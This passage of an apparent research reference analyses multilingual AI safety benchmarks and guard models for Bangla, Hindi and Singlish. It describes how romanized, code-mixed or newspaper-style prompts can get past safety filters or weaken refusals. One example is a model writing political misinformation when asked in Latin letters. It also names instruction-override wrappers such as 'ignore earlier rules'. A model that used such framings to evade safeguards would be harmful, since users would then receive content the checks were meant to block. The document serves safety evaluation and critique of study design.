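Such checks can be misleading. Chua and colleagues measured how close in meaning translations were to the Singlish originals by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers representing each text) from an OpenAI model. Even the experts' Tamil translations scored only 31 out of 100, compared with 67 for their Chinese ones. The experts' Tamil was unlikely to be that bad, so the measure probably works poorly for Tamil. But when GPT-4o mini translated its own Tamil back into Singlish, the result scored 81, higher than for Chinese or Malay. A buyer can't tell from either score whether a Tamil speaker would find the prompt natural.

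### What a guard learns from converted prompts

Unnatural prompts can still be useful for training. The best evidence is the experiment from the beginning of this reference, in which Kabir and colleagues trained guards on different forms of the same prompts. Their score, macro-F1, is built from two simpler measures. For the label "severe", precision is the share of the guard's "severe" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of truly severe prompts that it finds. F1 combines them:

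F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A guard with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.62, or 62 on a scale of 100. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the four labels. For the guard trained on all three forms, the scores on romanized prompts were 97.9 (safe), 79.9 (offensive), 79.5 (harmful) and 80.1 (severe):

macro-F1 = (97.9 + 79.9 + 79.5 + 80.1) ÷ 4 ≈ 84.4

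The guard trained only on Bengali script scored 87.2 on that script but 39.4 on romanized prompts. It labeled 43.3% of the romanized prompts correctly, while a program that called everything safe would have been right 34.1% of the time. The guard started from MuRIL, a model already trained on romanized text, but that general training evidently wasn't enough for this task.

Training on the mixed form hardly helped, probably because its Bangla words were still in Bengali script. The guard trained on all three forms had three times as many prompts, but that explains little of its better score, because the guard trained on the romanized form alone did almost as well (80.2) with no more prompts than the script-only guard. Smaller differences are less certain because Kabir and colleagues trained the full guard only once, and a second run might score slightly higher or lower.

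A developer should therefore include romanized prompts in the training data, and even machine-made ones are probably much better than none. But because the same software romanized the training and test prompts, the 84.4 doesn't measure how well the guard would handle people's own spellings.

The near-perfect score on safe prompts should also be read with caution, because the guard may have simply learned to recognise templates. Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 are product complaints that the team made from a small number of templates, and the guard labelled every one correctly in all three forms. This test can't show whether the guard would let through a different kind of prompt, such as a question in romanized Bangla about how to get into a locked house.

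A fairly cheap experiment would settle part of this. Bangla speakers could read 200 of the test prompts in Bengali script, including some new harmless ones, and retype them as they would on their phones. Each retyped prompt would differ from the software's version only in spelling, so the difference between the guard's scores on the two sets would show how much the 84.4 depends on the software's spelling.

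## Do natively written prompts give different results from converted ones?

Natively written prompts clearly differ from converted ones in subject matter. It is much less certain whether models also respond to them differently, because hardly anyone has tested the same request in both versions. The studies that come closest compare different requests or software-generated versions, and some of their results seem to contradict each other.

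### What converted prompts leave out

After reading some samples of another supplier's Hindi hate prompts, Tattle Civic Tech judged them too formal and about the wrong groups for India. Islam and colleagues searched twelve English safety collections for 20 Bangladeshi harm terms and found only one match, "dowry", in a prompt unrelated to Bangladesh.

The same collections mention methamphetamine 290 times but never *yaba*, the pill that contains it. They mention money laundering 177 times but never bKash, a mobile payment service that Bangladeshi fraudsters often exploit. They name India 85 times and Bangladesh twice. Translating these English collections would produce Bangla prompts about drugs and fraud in general, but the prompts wouldn't mention the drug or the payment service that a Bangladeshi user would.

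More than half of the 80,587 prompts come from one of the twelve collections, so the search was less broad than the number of collections suggests. A word search also misses any prompt that describes a local fraud without naming the service. Islam and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the missing words cause unsafe answers.

Conversion can also damage a prompt's meaning. LinguaSafe, the twelve-language safety collection, has 45,000 entries, according to *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026). According to Islam and colleagues, its developers reported a 71% error rate when a language model translated prompts into Bengali, and they argued for writing prompts directly in the language. This is a strong reason to check machine translations, but the error rate only measures translation quality, and a model might respond to a clumsy prompt much as it would to a good one.

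### Human-written and machine-drafted prompts

BanglaSafe seems to compare native and machine-drafted prompts directly. Islam and colleagues tested 18 models, which gave harmful or partly harmful answers to 47.6% of the prompts a native speaker wrote and 56.9% of those Claude Opus 4.7 drafted. By these figures, machine-drafted prompts make models look about nine points less safe.

The mix of prompt forms explains very little of the gap between the two sets. Banglish prompts, which draw the fewest unsafe answers, make up 25% of the human-written set and 20% of the machine-drafted one. If every prompt had drawn unsafe answers at the average rate for its form, the unsafe-answer rate would have been 53.3% for the human-written set and 53.7% for the machine-drafted set. The mix of harms explains even less, assuming the drafting model spread its prompts evenly over the categories.

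The difference may instead come from the requests themselves, because nobody matched the human writer's cases with the machine's. The writer may have asked for less detail, or described crimes that models recognise more easily. The judge is another possible cause, because Claude Opus 4.7 also decided which answers were unsafe. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave a similar overall rate (50.0% against 53.6%), but Islam and colleagues don't report its verdicts separately for the two sets. The 570 machine-drafted prompts also come from only 114 cases, so the margin of error is wider than it would be for 570 unrelated prompts.

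Even a perfectly matched comparison of these two sets would measure the effect of who wrote the prompt, not whether it was converted from another language. The model composed its Bangla prompts from a plan of each case instead of translating them from English, and 110 of the 309 human-written prompts are in English. Yoo and colleagues found that machine translations drew fewer unsafe answers than human translations of the same requests, so machine involvement doesn't always push the rate up.

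### The style of Bangla makes a bigger difference

BanglaSafe's five forms differ from each other by more than its two kinds of author do.

| Form | Harmful or partly harmful answers | Fully harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct English | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English from a researcher | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Formal Bangla, as in a newspaper | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Banglish, to a friend | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Official Bangla | 55.7% | 14.0% |

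Islam and colleagues tested 174 requests in both newspaper Bangla and Banglish. Models gave unsafe answers 17 percentage points more often to the newspaper versions. All but one of the 18 models showed a difference in this direction, and the exception was a very small model that rarely gave an unsafe answer to anything in Bangla.

The newspaper prompts got more half-harmful answers but fewer fully harmful ones than direct English did. One of the researchers read 200 of the unsafe answers and found that 194 were written as newspaper articles, with features such as invented bylines and expert quotations. The models apparently treated the request as a writing task. The 200 answers came from the models and categories with the highest rates, so the share written as articles may be lower elsewhere.

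Anyone who converts an English prompt into Bangla has to choose a style, because the English doesn't indicate which one to use. If translation software tends to produce formal Bangla, that alone might change the results by more than the nine-point difference between human and machine authors.

However, BanglaSafe doesn't show the effect of formality alone, because the purpose of its requests changes along with the style. A stiffly translated request for help could score between the newspaper and Banglish versions, or outside that range.

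### Are local harms harder for models?

Kabir and colleagues tested six language models on the unsafe prompts they gathered for their Bangla guard. They counted an answer as appropriate if the model refused a harmful or severe request, or responded safely and usefully to a prompt that was merely offensive. The table shows the average share of appropriate answers for each source.

| Source | Unsafe prompts tested | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanized |
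|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 63 | 83.3% | 78.0% | 64.0% |
| XSafety | 520 | 81.1% | 79.7% | 69.2% |
| LinguaSafe | 594 | 80.9% | 79.5% | 71.2% |
| IndicSafe | 66 | 68.4% | 70.7% | 58.3% |
| BanglaSafe | 108 | 53.9% | 53.5% | 53.1% |

Models did far worse on BanglaSafe than on the other sources in Bangla script. Kabir and colleagues describe BanglaSafe as natively written and most of the other sources as translated or adapted from English, so the table looks like strong evidence that native prompts are harder.

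But most of BanglaSafe isn't native in that sense. The comparison used only its three Bangla forms, and a language model drafted 342 of their 541 prompts (63%). The contrast is better described as one between prompts built around Bangladeshi cases and prompts that mostly aren't.

The datasets also differ in severity, with about 81% of BanglaSafe items labeled "severe" compared with 15% for XSafety. But severity made little difference to the answers, as models responded appropriately to 78.3% of offensive prompts, 77.2% of harmful ones and 79.6% of severe ones. At those rates, BanglaSafe's mix of labels would produce a score of about 79% rather than 53.9%.

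Severity strongly affects another result in the same study. When the models had to label prompts instead of answering them, they labelled only 9.0% of the BanglaSafe items correctly. They were bad at recognizing severe prompts from any source, labelling only 12.3% of them correctly overall, so they were likely to score badly on a set made up mostly of severe prompts. The team's own guard model labelled 84.3% of the BanglaSafe items correctly, but a program that labelled every item "severe" would have got 81.5%.

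Local content is only one possible explanation for the low rate of appropriate answers. About two-thirds of BanglaSafe's Bangla prompts are in the newspaper or official style, and both styles drew more unsafe answers than Banglish in the tests by Islam and colleagues. The labels may also be too strict for some of these prompts. Kabir and colleagues gave every prompt in a category the same label without rereading it, so a model that wrote a careful article about dowry violence could lose credit for not refusing. Results for the Banglish items alone would help separate the effects of content and style.

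Part of the gap could also come from the small number of cases. The team kept variants of one case together, so the 108 items may cover only about 36 cases. A few that models handle badly could lower the average, but probably not by the full 14 to 29 points.

LinguaSafe includes natively written prompts, yet its score is almost the same as that of XSafety, a translated set. This is only weak evidence against the idea that native writing makes prompts harder, because the published results don't separate LinguaSafe's native prompts from its translated ones, and the average could hide a difference between them.

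### Does mixing hide harm from a filter?

PLACES provides the best comparison that starts with prompts people wrote themselves. Rastogi and colleagues used Google Translate to turn the non-English words in the code-mixed prompts into English, then ran both versions through two filters: ShieldGemma, a Google model that checks prompts for harm, and Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity.

| Result | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
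|---|---|---|
| Both versions safe | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| English unsafe, mixed safe | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| English safe, mixed unsafe | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Both versions unsafe | 3.33% | 15.66% |

ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of the prompts in English (2.13% only in English and 3.33% in both versions), so it missed 39% of those prompts when they were code-mixed. Perspective API missed 25% of the prompts it had flagged in English. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that code-mixed prompts can get past filters that would catch the English versions.

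That is true of some prompts, but the filters made nearly as many changes in the opposite direction. ShieldGemma flagged 4.90% of the mixed prompts, and 32% of those passed as safe in English. Mixing therefore lowered the share of flagged prompts by 0.56 percentage points:

5.46% − 4.90% = 0.56 points

The net change for Perspective API was 0.30 points. Someone who looked only at the prompts flagged in code-mixed form could just as fairly claim that translating into English hides harm.

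The changes can be arbitrary. In one published example, a filter flagged a request for a picture of a man holding *igiya*, the Hausa word for "rope", but accepted the same request with the English word. The filter seems to have reacted to the unfamiliar word rather than to any danger.

If the test covered the roughly 4,100 mixed prompts in PLACES, a net change of 0.56 points or more would occur about 6% of the time even if mixing made no difference. A change at least as large as Perspective API's 0.30 points would occur over 50% of the time. So there is weak evidence that mixing has a small effect on the first filter, and practically no evidence that it affects Perspective API.

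The true effect may be larger than the measured one if the language-detection software let in English captions with foreign names, since translation would barely have changed them. The students had also learned to write prompts that look innocent but produce a harmful image, which helps explain why ShieldGemma let through more than 90% of them in either version. If ShieldGemma misses a prompt even in English, we can't tell whether mixing languages would have hidden it.

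### Why do studies disagree about romanized prompts?

Findings on romanization seem to conflict. Kabir and colleagues found that models did worse on romanized Bangla, but *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found that romanized attacks succeeded much less often than attacks in native script. In BanglaSafe, the casual Banglish prompts drew the safest responses.

BanglaSafe's Banglish prompts are almost entirely in Bengali script, so they don't test romanization and don't belong in this argument. Among its official prompts, those with more Latin letters drew unsafe answers somewhat more often (a rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match), but they may also have asked for more technical detail.

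The other two studies did test romanized text, all of it produced by software. They also counted different things.

| Study | Measure | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | Unsafe prompts that models labelled safe | 47.0% | 63.4% |
| Kabir and colleagues | Appropriate answers | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| Kabir and colleagues | Harmful requests that models complied with | 35.8% | 34.0% |
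| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | Successful attacks | 75.5% | 41.6% |

A model that can't read a romanized prompt will do badly on some of these measures and well on others. When asked for a label, it will probably choose "safe", which counts as a failure. It may answer a prompt with something irrelevant, which is inappropriate but doesn't count as compliance.

*IndicJR* can make a confused model look safe. Its main test required the model to return a decision (refuse, comply or abstain) and a reason in a fixed data format. If the model broke the format, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri recorded an abstention, which does not count as a successful attack. Any drop in successful attacks with romanized input may simply mean that models broke the format more often.

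The published rates don't show why attacks succeeded less often with romanized text. For Sarvam, a model built for Indian languages, the paper reports a 96% attack success rate and an 85% abstention rate, which can hardly both be shares of the same prompts. If the success rate excludes abstentions, they can't explain the drop. A count of refusals, abstentions and broken replies in each script would answer the question.

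A more basic problem with treating these as attacks is that the underlying texts are harmless Wikipedia passages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrapped them in instructions such as an order to ignore earlier rules or to reply in a different format. In one published example, an Odia passage explains how doors keep a house secure. The model agreed to process it, which counted as a successful attack. The test measures whether a model keeps to a required format when instructed to deviate, which matters to software developers but is different from refusing a dangerous request.

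When the researchers let models answer freely instead of in a fixed format, success rates rose to nearly 100%. This is unsurprising, since a passage about doors contains nothing harmful.

*IndicJR* also uses "mixed" for text that alternates between native and Latin script line by line. Attacks using this text succeeded 48.8% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of mixing two languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri write that they authored prompts directly in each language, but the passages come from Wikipedia and the harmful requests from templates, and nobody composed them as messages to a chatbot.

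### Refusing or not understanding?

The average rate of harmful compliance that Kabir and colleagues report barely changed with romanization, falling from 35.8% to 34.0%, but the rate rose for some of the six models and fell for others. The last two columns of the table show how well each model handled offensive prompts that didn't ask for harmful help and should have received a useful answer.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests: Bangla script | Romanized | Answered offensive prompts well: Bangla script | Romanized |
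|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2% | 40.5% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3% | 41.1% | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 53.0% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3% | 29.6% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
| Command A+ | 32.0% | 17.8% | 71.0% | 25.2% |
| TigerLLM | 39.8% | 21.9% | 75.8% | 32.8% |

Command A+ and TigerLLM evidently understood little of the romanized text. They appeared to become much safer when the text was in Latin letters, but they also stopped giving useful answers to the offensive prompts, and Command A+ labelled 91.7% of all romanized prompts safe, regardless of content.

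The other four models still answered the offensive prompts about as well as before, so they could read romanized Bangla, but they complied with harmful requests more often, by an average of about five points. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, refused to write political misinformation when asked in Bengali script but wrote it when asked in Latin letters. Romanization therefore seems to weaken the safety training of models that understand it. Other models are harmless mostly because they don't understand the request.

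This would reconcile much of the evidence, though the compliance figures are shaky. Two language models judged each answer, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed only 48.2% of the time on whether an answer complied, compared with 81.9% on whether it was appropriate. The judges also counted minor or ambiguous help as compliance, and only 5% to 22% of the answers to harmful and severe requests gave substantial help.

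Guard models can also score better by accident. Llama Guard 3, an older guard from Meta, missed 51.8% of unsafe prompts in romanized Bengali, down from 57.3% in Bengali script, but it also flagged far more of the safe prompts (19.8%, up from 1.0%). Two newer multilingual guards, PolyGuard and IndicGuard, missed 60.4% and 62.9% of the romanized unsafe prompts, about twice as many as in Bengali script.

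Code-mixing had much less effect than romanization in this study. The share of unsafe prompts that models labelled safe rose only from 47.0% to 49.1%, and the share of appropriate answers fell by 1.3 percentage points. But a word-swapping program made the mixed prompts, so the effect may not be as small for prompts that people mix themselves. Kabir and colleagues cite an earlier study, not about safety, in which training on artificial code-mixed text improved models less than training on real code-mixed text did.

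### The missing experiment

To test whether native writing changes the result, a team would need natively written and converted versions of the same request. Asking a Hindi speaker to write a natural Hindi version of an English prompt would produce only a careful translation.

Starting with the native speaker would be better. Someone describes a situation aloud in Hindi, and the native speaker types the request as they would on a phone. A translator then puts it into plain English, and a second person or a program converts the English back into Hindi without seeing the original. A harmless set of these three versions might look like this:

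| Version | The request |
|---|---|
| Natively written | yaar chabi kho gyi, andr kse jau? |
| English translation | I've lost my key. How do I get in? |
| Converted from the English | mujhse meri chabi kho gayi hai. main andar kaise pravesh karun? |
| Native version in Devanagari | यार चाबी खो गई, अंदर कैसे जाऊँ? |

The converted version leaves out *yaar* ("mate") and adds *pravesh karun*, a formal way to say "enter". Comparing it with the native version therefore tests wording and spelling together. The Devanagari version has the same words as the native one, so comparing them tests only the effect of script.

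This design deliberately gives the converted prompt the same subject as the native one, so it can't measure what a dataset loses when its ideas come from America. That requires a separate comparison between different sets of requests. Keeping the two comparisons apart would avoid the main weakness of the BanglaSafe results, where content, style and author all vary together.

Judges should sort each answer into one of four groups: a refusal, a safe and useful answer, a harmful answer, or a reply that misses the point. The team should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to restate each request in English. If it can't, a harmless reply isn't evidence that the model was being cautious. Judges should see the English translation of the request beside the answer, not the version the model received, so that odd spelling doesn't influence them.

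How many pairs this takes depends on two quantities. One is *p*, the share of pairs in which the two versions get different results. The other is *d*, the net difference after results in opposite directions cancel out. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

pairs needed = (1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²))² ÷ d²

In the PLACES test, ShieldGemma changed its verdict on 3.70% of prompts (2.13% + 1.57%), with a net difference of 0.56 points:

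(1.96 × √0.037 + 0.84 × √(0.037 − 0.0056²))² ÷ 0.0056² ≈ 9,300 pairs

That is more than twice the number of mixed prompts in PLACES. Detecting Perspective API's smaller net change would take about 89,000 pairs. A larger difference would take far fewer pairs to detect.

| Pairs with different results | Net difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.70% | 0.56 points | 9,300 |
| 20% | 5 points | 625 |
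| 20% | 10 points | 155 |

The 20% is a guess, and a pilot with 50 harmless and mildly harmful pairs would give a better estimate. Even a small team could write 155 pairs. If the team found no clear difference, it could reasonably conclude that the effect is probably smaller than ten percentage points, but not that there is no effect.

Those 155 pairs would support one overall comparison for one model and one language. A team that wanted a separate answer for each of twelve hazard categories would need about 1,860 pairs. Running the same 155 pairs through 18 models would produce 2,790 results, but they wouldn't be independent, because models tend to fail on the same prompts. Fifteen people who each write about ten requests would also provide better evidence than one person who writes all 155.
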